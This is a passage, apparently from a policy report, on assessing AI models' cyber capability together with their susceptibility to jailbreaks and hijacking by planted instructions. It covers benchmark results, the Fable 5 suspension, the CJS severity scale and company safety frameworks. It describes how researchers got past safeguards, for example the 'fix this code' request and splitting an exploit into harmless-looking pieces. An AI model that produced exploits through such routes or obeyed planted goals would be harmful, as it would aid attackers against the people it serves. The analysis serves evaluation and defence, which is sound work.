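The capability scores don't fit the completion term well either. The 21.4% on ExploitBench includes partial credit, so it isn't a completion rate. CTF-Archive does count completed tasks, but the model knew it was supposed to hack and had the tools to do so. In the hijacking test, its tools handled email, calendars and documents, and none of the planted goals required an exploit.

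The estimate also depends on the task's difficulty. CAISI combines its cyber benchmarks on one scale, which assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty. The gap between them determines the chance of success. Every 400 points of difference changes the odds by a factor of ten, so a model with an even chance at one task would have about a 9% chance at a task 400 points harder. Evaluators could place a planted task on this scale by having several models attempt it openly. That would give a better baseline than an average over unrelated challenges, but evaluators would still have to measure how much of its skill a model keeps when hijacked.

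In every chapter, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with only its trained-in safeguards, so the model's results at least describe one configuration. For the American models, CAISI turned system-level safeguards off to measure capability and on to measure resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. Multiplying Opus 4.8's capability and susceptibility results would therefore combine two configurations. Ranking GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 by that product would be unfair to Opus 4.8, since the safeguards that helped it resist manipulation might also have stopped some of its hacking.

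The results allow a partial estimate of the risk from a user who wants help with an attack. GLM-5.2 refused no exploit-development tasks, so the chance of getting its help with this kind of work is close to 1, and its capability scores show roughly what help the user would get.

For openly malicious requests, however, the most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so multiplying its success rate by the model's normal skill would overstate the risk. This is the overlap problem again, with a negative covariance. These results also can't provide a completion rate, because CAISI scored the answers by looking for relevant keywords, and a detailed answer can still be wrong.

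The people who worry CAISI most may not use prompts at all. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. The hackers may have asked for exploits without mentioning crime, or altered the model itself, which anyone with the weights can do. The forum posts suggest that criminals will try to misuse the model, but they can't be used to estimate the number of attempts.

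For those users, the chance of getting past the safeguards is 1, so the added risk depends on how much GLM-5.2 improves on what they already had. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open-weight model, scored an estimated 32% on CTF-Archive, about seven points below GLM-5.2. By that measure, GLM-5.2's release gave criminals a modest improvement. AISI's tests of both models on its cyber ranges would be a better guide for attacks on company networks.

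The estimate of hijacking risk still needs a measure of how often GLM-5.2 completes a hacking task that a stranger has planted. An evaluator could measure this with a joint test that runs GLM-5.2 as a coding agent and uses CTF-Archive challenges it has already solved as the planted goals. The evaluator should use CAISI's adaptive search to find a pretext for the planted task, because the public attacks would probably produce no hijackings to study. A second baseline, using a copy of the model without its trained-in safeguards, would show whether the safeguards had lowered the capability scores. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an outside laboratory could run the whole test without the developer's permission.

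### A score, a table or separate limits

Evaluators can report the results for susceptibility to manipulation and offensive capability as a single score, as a table with two axes, or as a pass or fail against a limit on each. The best choice depends on who is making the decision and whether they can reverse it.

Single scores are popular because they produce a ranking. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, notes that many commercial risk-management tools have simple formulas built in that multiply risk factors together. The safety organisation Concordia AI publishes a Risk Index for AI models, and its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index for cyber offence rose 31% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. That figure alone doesn't show whether models had become more capable or less safe. The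 GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices despite being among the most capable, presumably because their good safety results offset their capability.

Letting a low hijack rate offset a high offensive capability score is reasonable if the hijack rate is reliable, but that rate can rise as stronger attackers appear. Combining the two numbers into a single score can hide how much the risk estimate depends on the less reliable one.

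A score works best when a company uses it for one of its own agents and can estimate the attempts to hijack it, its permissions and the possible losses. In the earlier example with an expected harm of $30,000 a year, a monitor that halves the hijack rate would save about $15,000 a year, which the company can compare with the monitor's price. The company should calculate this saving for each possible fix rather than simply spend money on the agent with the highest score. An agent with an expected harm of $100,000 may have no cheap fix, while closing one network connection might remove most of the risk from an agent with an expected harm of $40,000.

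A two-axis table reports capability and safety separately. Concordia also publishes a version called the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of the models on it were reasoning models, which scored much higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. At least for these models, the table therefore shows something the index doesn't, which is that risk rose because capability improved without a matching improvement in safety.

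Models A and B from the earlier example would both be on such a frontier, since A is more skilled and B is easier to hijack. The table shouldn't rank them, and doesn't, because the ranking depends on how often attackers try and what they want. A table is therefore the right format for an institute like CAISI, whose readers will use the same model in very different ways. Each company can look up the model it is considering and account for the permissions it would grant and the number of attacks it expects.

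The table should contain numbers rather than labels such as "low" and "high". If "low" means a hijack rate under 1%, models at 0.1% and 0.9% get the same label although one is hijacked nine times as often. The table should also have a separate row for each setting, because combining settings would hide the overlap, as an average does. Where a joint test exists, its result should go in a third column, since readers can't work it out from the other two.

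Even on capability alone, the ranking of two models can depend on which test the evaluator picks. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but lost to it on ExploitBench.

A company can turn the results into a rule by setting a separate limit on each. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its members' safety frameworks require additional safeguards for a model that reaches a capability threshold. A company could add a limit on the hijack rate. Such rules are quick to apply and leave little room for argument, but they can reject the safer of two agents. Suppose the limits are a 1% hijack rate and a 50% completion rate. An agent at 0.9% and 49% passes with a joint rate of about 0.44%, while an agent at 0.1% and 60% fails even though its joint rate is only 0.06%.

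Treating the second agent more strictly can still be right. A limit on skill protects the company even if the estimate of the agent's hijack rate is wrong, and a mistake about a very skilled agent does more harm. Limits are therefore most useful when a decision is urgent or irreversible, or when one of the numbers is unreliable.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2's successor with its scores on ExploitBench and another cyber benchmark, but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security companies tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The decision to publish weights should depend on a limit on capability without safeguards, and a low hijack rate should not offset a high capability score. A company that later runs the same model as a coding agent can reverse its decision, so a joint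 rate measured in its own setting would serve it better.

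## Scoring a jailbreak by the capability it exposes

People keep finding jailbreaks after a developer releases a model, and the developer has to decide how urgent each one is. That depends largely on how much of the model's offensive capability the jailbreak exposes. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so sharply that Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks.

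### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity classifiers, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

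Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking skills of every leading developer's models worried him. Fortune (2026) also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it isn't clear who prompted the tests. Amazon's public statement said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

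Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

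Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order at the time. Accounts of the government's reasons come mostly from unnamed people. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

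### What the Amazon researchers got

Most of the public detail comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her review. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so the patches revealed where the flaws were. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the patches, which took some manual work.

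Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this code was what had alarmed the White House. Anthropic describes the whole finding as routine defensive work. That description is convincing for the patches but less so for the exploit code, because under Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5, exploit development is high-risk work that the classifiers should block.

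Anthropic's best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals signed a letter organised by Stamos that made much the same argument. But this comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same three words would have produced if the code had contained a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find.

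Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 had found the same flaws, so the fix probably took little away from attackers.

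The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. His wording suggests that the new safeguards had changed the government's assessment, although Anthropic says the risk was always small. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary, not a CAISI report.

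### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which it gives Mythos models to defenders. A few days later it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

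Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | One flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
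| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or obvious |

Anthropic separates capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, from ease of weaponization, which concerns expertise in using language models. It does so because a jailbreak might need an expert prompter and still produce something that only a novice hacker would find useful.

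The four scores add up to a provisional level. Graders may raise this level, for instance if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software or no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. However, if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Capability gain therefore works like a factor in the expected-harm formula, where one zero makes the whole product zero.

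The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system on 10 November. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are similar to three of Anthropic's criteria.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, since weaker models could do the same work. The finding therefore rates CJS-0, and the other three criteria do not affect the rating.

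The technique would have scored fairly high. It had some breadth, because it exposed several flaws and anyone can ask a model to fix any piece of code, but it didn't help with other parts of an attack, such as moving between machines. It was easy to use, since it took one short request, though the attacker would still have had to turn most of the patches into exploits. It deserves full marks for discoverability, because programmers ask models to fix code all the time and an attacker could have found the technique by accident.

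The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether capability gain is zero or one. An official who suspected that the request would also work on harder code could reasonably have scored capability gain as one, and then the other scores would have counted. The rule about quick fixes could also raise the rating. Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem fits that rule, though she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone. Anthropic's draft is unclear about whether graders can raise a finding's rating once a zero has stopped the scoring.

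The scale also doesn't measure what a jailbreak reveals about the safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards restrict a model that can carry out whole attacks. If researchers get past them in two days, even for something minor, a more serious jailbreak may soon follow. This is perhaps the best argument for the government's reaction, although the officials quoted in the press didn't put it quite this way.

Anthropic's partial answer is to set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then unlock some of those requests without coming close to exposing the dangerous capabilities. An outside test supports this, at least for the improved safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks,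 and that Fable 5 withstood the attempts.

### How software and agents are scored

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need, and how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected systems. Organisations can then adjust the score for known exploitation and how much the affected system matters to them.

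CVSS also involves more calibration than a sum of four scores. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare them, and used the answers to rank the sets from least to most severe.

CVSS has no metric for an AI model's skill, and it fits jailbreaks badly. When a user gets a chatbot to write an exploit, the chatbot loses no data and keeps running. The damage comes later, on somebody else's computer, so CVSS would give the jailbreak a score near zero. It fits hijacking better, because a hijacked agent can leak or destroy data on the system where it runs.

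OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing an AI scoring system called AIVSS, which initially focuses on agents. It had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose author is a founding member of the project. Version 0.5 combined a flaw's CVSS score with a second score for features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. These features reflect how freely an agent can act but not how well it can hack, so two agents with the same tools could get the same score even if only one could write a browser exploit.

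| System | What it rates | The AI's offensive skill | What the AI can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A flaw in software | Left out | Partly counted, as damage to affected systems |
| AIVSS (version 0.5) | A weakness in an agent | Mostly left out | Counted, through autonomy and tools |
| CJS | A jailbreak of a model | Counted, as a gain over existing tools | Left out |

CVSS scores have also been misused. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing flaws largely by their CVSS base scores. Resilient Cyber cites research that found prioritizing flaws this way was no better than choosing them at random, and notes that the government has since adopted a decision process that considers factors such as active exploitation. Anthropic wants the CJS scale to help governments judge when to act, so officials may likewise be tempted to treat a level as an automatic trigger for action.

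### When rival models catch up

Capability gain measures marginal capability, which is what a jailbroken model adds to the tools attackers already have. Absolute capability is what the jailbroken model can do, regardless of those tools. A marginal score falls whenever rival models improve, even if the harm does not decrease.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

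This example is convenient because defenders have had years to fix Log4Shell. If five rival models instead become able to find an unpatched flaw, the capability gain from jailbreaking a sixth model falls to zero. But an attack that uses the flaw does as much damage as before, and more people can carry it out.

Marginal capability is still the right measure for a developer deciding whether to act alone. Blocking a technique or suspending a model disrupts legitimate users' work, and the only benefit is that it limits attackers. It barely limits them if they can switch to another model that does the same job. An absolute measure would also end up flagging ordinary work, because today's advanced capability may become common defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out.

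However, a marginal score can be badly misleading for the industry as a whole. Suppose attackers can jailbreak any of three closed models to write the same exploit, and can't get it anywhere else. Each jailbreak scores zero because the other two models can write it too, so the score gives no developer a reason to fix its own model. If all three developers fixed their models, attackers would lose the capability.

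In FAR.AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking as well as Fable 5 did, but testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If graders count jailbroken rival models as existing tools, weak safeguards at two companies lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at all the others. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with widely available tools and models, but doesn't specify whether those include jailbroken rival models.

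Graders could reduce the problem by measuring the gain against two baselines. The first would include everything attackers can use today, and the gain over it is what a single developer needs to know. The second would include only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and open-weight models, and the gain over it would show what developers could still prevent if they all acted. In the example of the three closed models, the gain over the second baseline would be large, and each developer would have to explain why it had left its jailbreak open.

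### Who does the grading

Developers have an interest in low ratings, and scoring jailbreaks by capability gain leaves them a lot of room for judgement. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it and published screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic concluded that this was not a real jailbreak because some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may well have been right, but it both set the test for a real jailbreak and judged the evidence.

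The Amazon finding got more outside scrutiny, though Anthropic picked the outside reviewer. Amazon is also both an investor in Anthropic and a partner in drafting the scale. (Its report did Anthropic a great deal of harm, so the investment evidently didn't keep it quiet.)

Capability gain is fairly easy to check, because anyone who has the prompts and the code can try them on other models. The developer can give the jailbreak to a tester it doesn't control instead of publishing it. CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests both models and safeguards.

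Resilient Cyber would go further and give control of the standard itself to an independent body such as OWASP. So far the industry seems to be keeping control. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to start a new standards body, without government oversight, around the end of the year.

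A scale also can't rate jailbreaks that nobody reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside pressure shapes developers' reporting channels more than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension, but it doesn't pay researchers for submissions. Its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks remains much more closed.

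### Adding access for hijacking

The CJS scale rates what a user gains from a model's skill, so it can't yet rate hijacking. Khan demonstrated an attack on Cline's bug-sorting agent that needed no hacking skill from the agent. The capability gain was therefore zero, and the finding would be rated CJS-0, even though the attack opened a route to Cline's publishing credentials.

The score is missing a term for access, meaning what the attacker can reach through the manipulated agent's permissions. Resilient Cyber calls for something similar in scoring jailbreaks, because the same technique is far more serious against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot.

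If a fifth score is added for access, graders should stop only when capability gain and access are both zero. Otherwise, a zero for capability gain would still end the scoring. Graders also need to consider how far the agent's skill could extend its access, which a joint test can help them judge. Access alone would determine the rating for an email assistant, while retained skill would also count for a coding agent with a command line.

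The scoring of ease of weaponization would also change. An attacker who hijacks a model usually can't intervene after planting the text, so graders should score how often the text works without further help and without the attacker knowing what the user will ask for.

A developer can't score access for every customer, because each customer grants different permissions. CVSS leaves this adjustment to the organisation using the software, and Resilient Cyber observes that most organisations never make it. Developers could make the adjustment easier by publishing ratings for a few common set-ups, such as an email assistant and a coding agent with a command line, so that a customer only has to pick the closest one.

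## What safety frameworks and rules require

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which define the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. For cyberattacks, most of these frameworks consider a model's skill together with its resistance to jailbreaks. They contain very little about skilled agents that an outsider has hijacked.

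### What triggers a cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that this wording is vague and that AI could make human attackers much more effective before it automates anything. The post also considered the Critical level extremely high, but OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

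OpenAI takes more caution when it is unsure whether a model has reached a capability level, without waiting for proof. After assessing earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, it announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Anthropic splits the subject between two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy's table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Cyberattacks come under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal obligations.

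That framework has two cyber tiers. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete large operations. In Tier 2, it carries out complete operations by itself, develops novel offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. The company says the model is getting closer to Tier 2 but that it has not yet seen novel offensive capability from the model.

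Anthropic presumably uses "novel" to mean new kinds of attack, whereas a model can meet OpenAI's Critical level with exploits for previously unknown flaws. The same skill might therefore cross the top threshold at one company and not at the other. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 had to find flaws in fully patched open-source programs without any clues and start building exploits for them. On 17 targets it earned the top grade, for taking control of what the program does next.

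In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the system card that its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra mitigations. In a post about the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had narrowed these levels to the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, the company added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, to some domains. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

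Unlike the others, Meta's original 2025 framework starts from outcomes, including the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. A hijacked agent could in principle cause that outcome, just as a malicious user could, so this approach leaves more room for testing susceptibility to manipulation and offensive capability together. But Meta still assesses what the model can do, and being easy to manipulate does not put a model over a cyber threshold at any of these companies.

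### Whether jailbreak resistance decides release

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its resistance to jailbreaks matters a great deal. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. The company estimates how likely severe harm is once the model is deployed with its safeguards in place. On paper, OpenAI already considers skill and jailbreak resistance together, and would delay deploying a very skilled model with weak safeguards.

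However, the framework sets no pass mark, and according to the forum post, it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, so OpenAI's decision to release Astra despite its Critical rating depended on its own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model using a safety case, a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a governance body within the company must approve the safety case before general release. A safety case could easily include a joint test of susceptibility to manipulation and offensive capability, but the company decides what evidence to include.

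Anthropic uses jailbreak resistance to decide who gets which version of a model, Fable or Mythos. The company added cyber safeguards to Fable 5.1 even though the model was only in Tier 1, so it didn't base that decision on the tier alone.

The clearest link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks is in the Responsible Scaling Policy's section on chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are hard to bypass reliably with jailbreaks. The standard rises with capability until even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to succeed. The policy doesn't set the same standard for cyberattacks. The standard is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

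The policy does address one problem with scoring jailbreaks by capability gain. Anthropic promises that its regular published Risk Reports on its models will acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if rival models make Anthropic's own contribution small. If a comparison with rival models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. That would be a useful rule for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, but the policy doesn't require the reports to cover cyberattacks.

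### Where hijacking belongs

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework. It is also researching other categories, such as autonomous replication and the bypassing of safety mechanisms. The last of these concerns a model that undermines its own controls, not hijacking, in which an outsider manipulates the model.

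"Harmful manipulation" is another misleading label. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for it, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's compliance framework also has tiers for it, which concern a model that manipulates people, for example by running an influence campaign. Searching these documents for "manipulation" will mostly turn up material on models manipulating people rather than on models being manipulated.

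Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing hijacking in its row on misaligned AI, which covers systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out catastrophic sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". An outsider who hijacked an agent inside an AI company could direct it toward such sabotage. Some of the recommended measures would help, such as restricting what agents can access and monitoring what they do. But evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage would give little assurance against hijacking, because a hijacked agent can do harm while trying to be helpful.

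In practice, these companies treat hijacking as a product security issue. They test for it and build defences, but a bad result doesn't move a model into a higher tier. If an email assistant leaks messages, the harm is serious for its owner but far from catastrophic, so this approach is reasonable there. It is less reasonable for a coding agent whose model has crossed a cyber threshold, because a single planted text can reach thousands of agents. If those agents can also break into the networks around them, the total damage could be very large.

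### The European Code and the Californian law

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Unsurprisingly, the laws share some of the frameworks' gaps.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its list of risk sources is broader than any in the company frameworks. It covers a model's capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities, and its propensities, such as a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. It also covers the conditions of deployment, including the tools a model can use, the amount of human oversight and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. For a coding agent, these risk sources include everything needed for a skilled hijacking.

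But the Code doesn't require developers to test those ingredients together. They must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities or other measures. Anthropic's cyber tiers, which serve as its tiers under the Code, describe only what a model can do. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, but its examples are jailbreaks and further training. A developer can therefore comply by measuring skill in one test and jailbreak resistance in another, without testing how an agent responds to an offensive goal planted in something it reads.

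California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

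That description arguably fits hijacking better than jailbreaking. An agent that reads a planted goal and breaks into company networks on its own has no meaningful oversight, since its owner doesn't know about the attack and the attacker isn't present. By contrast, a criminal who jailbreaks a model and directs every step of an attack is supervising the model. A developer that assessed only jailbreaks could therefore miss the case that the Californian definition covers most clearly. However, the law lets developers choose their tests, so it doesn't require a joint test either.

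### What the Fable 5.1 system card reports

System cards show how companies apply these rules. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is especially useful because it reports detailed tests of both susceptibility to manipulation and offensive capability. It covers offensive capability and jailbreaks in chapter 3 and hijacking in chapter 5.

Anthropic ran the capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. On ExploitBench, the model produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. In a test on an older version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 runs, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

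Anthropic then tested whether users could access this skill through Fable 5.1. Its automated attacker, a model without safety training, could send up to 400 requests per task and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. The tasks included building ransomware and stealing data, and a program checked whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

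Three outside companies also tried to jailbreak it:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it obtained one with the help of a weaker model, after asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that each looked harmless.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
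- Gray Swan's Shade got no working exploits in 24 scenarios involving known flaws. It also asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and got useful information on two.

Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done comparable work in Trajectory Labs' four sessions without Fable 5.1's help. That would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but the card doesn't include a test of this. The results are otherwise good evidence that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are hard for a user to get past.

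The hijacking results depend much more on the setting and the attacker:

| Hijacking test | Fable 5.1 without added protection | With added protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier version of Shade, per attempt | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade, per attempt | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, Shade, per attempt | 0.07% | 0.07% |
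| Browser, attacks by professionals, per attempt | 2.64% | 0% |

The added protection consists of probes that check the agent's tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, it also includes auto mode. Fable 5.1's ordinary cyber classifiers were on in every test.

Those classifiers connect the two chapters because they pass flagged requests to the less skilled Claude Opus 4.8, which then faces any hijacking attempt in those requests. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and attackers hijacked it in nearly nine in ten of the attempts it handled. They never hijacked Fable 5.1 in the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

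The cyber classifiers therefore seem to have made Fable 5.1 easier to hijack and its hijacked agents less skilled. Multiplying Fable 5.1's 57% hijacking rate by Mythos 5.1's 54% rate of full exploits gives a meaningless 31%, because the two rates come from different models.

The results also don't show that Fable 5.1 itself can't be hijacked. It answered only the requests the classifiers hadn't flagged, and the most dangerous planted instructions may have been among those sent to other models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where fewer requests went to other models, attacks rarely succeeded against Fable 5.1 or its replacements, and the success rates were about the same. Whether the fallback makes hijacking easier therefore depends on the attack.

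Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says it is working on how the different classifiers interact. But the card has no test in which an attacker plants an offensive goal and the evaluators measure how far the agent gets. The hijacking chapter comes closest by explaining which model answered. This identifies the model whose skills a hijacker would be using, but not how much of its skill the model would retain when hijacked.

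The card also gives no hijacking results for Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. Anthropic ran its hijacking tests on Fable 5.1 because most customers use that version. Mythos 5.1 has looser cyber safeguards, so fewer of its requests should go to Opus 4.8, and a successful hijacker would be more likely to reach the full model. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. That code is an obvious place for an attacker to plant instructions, and the model reading it is highly skilled. Human review limits the harm a bad fix could do, but customers can't tell from the card how often an attacker would succeed.

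### Newer cards from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the company again restricted Mythos to organisations that apply for access. The new system card still covers cyber and hijacking separately, in chapter 3 and section 5.2 respectively, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

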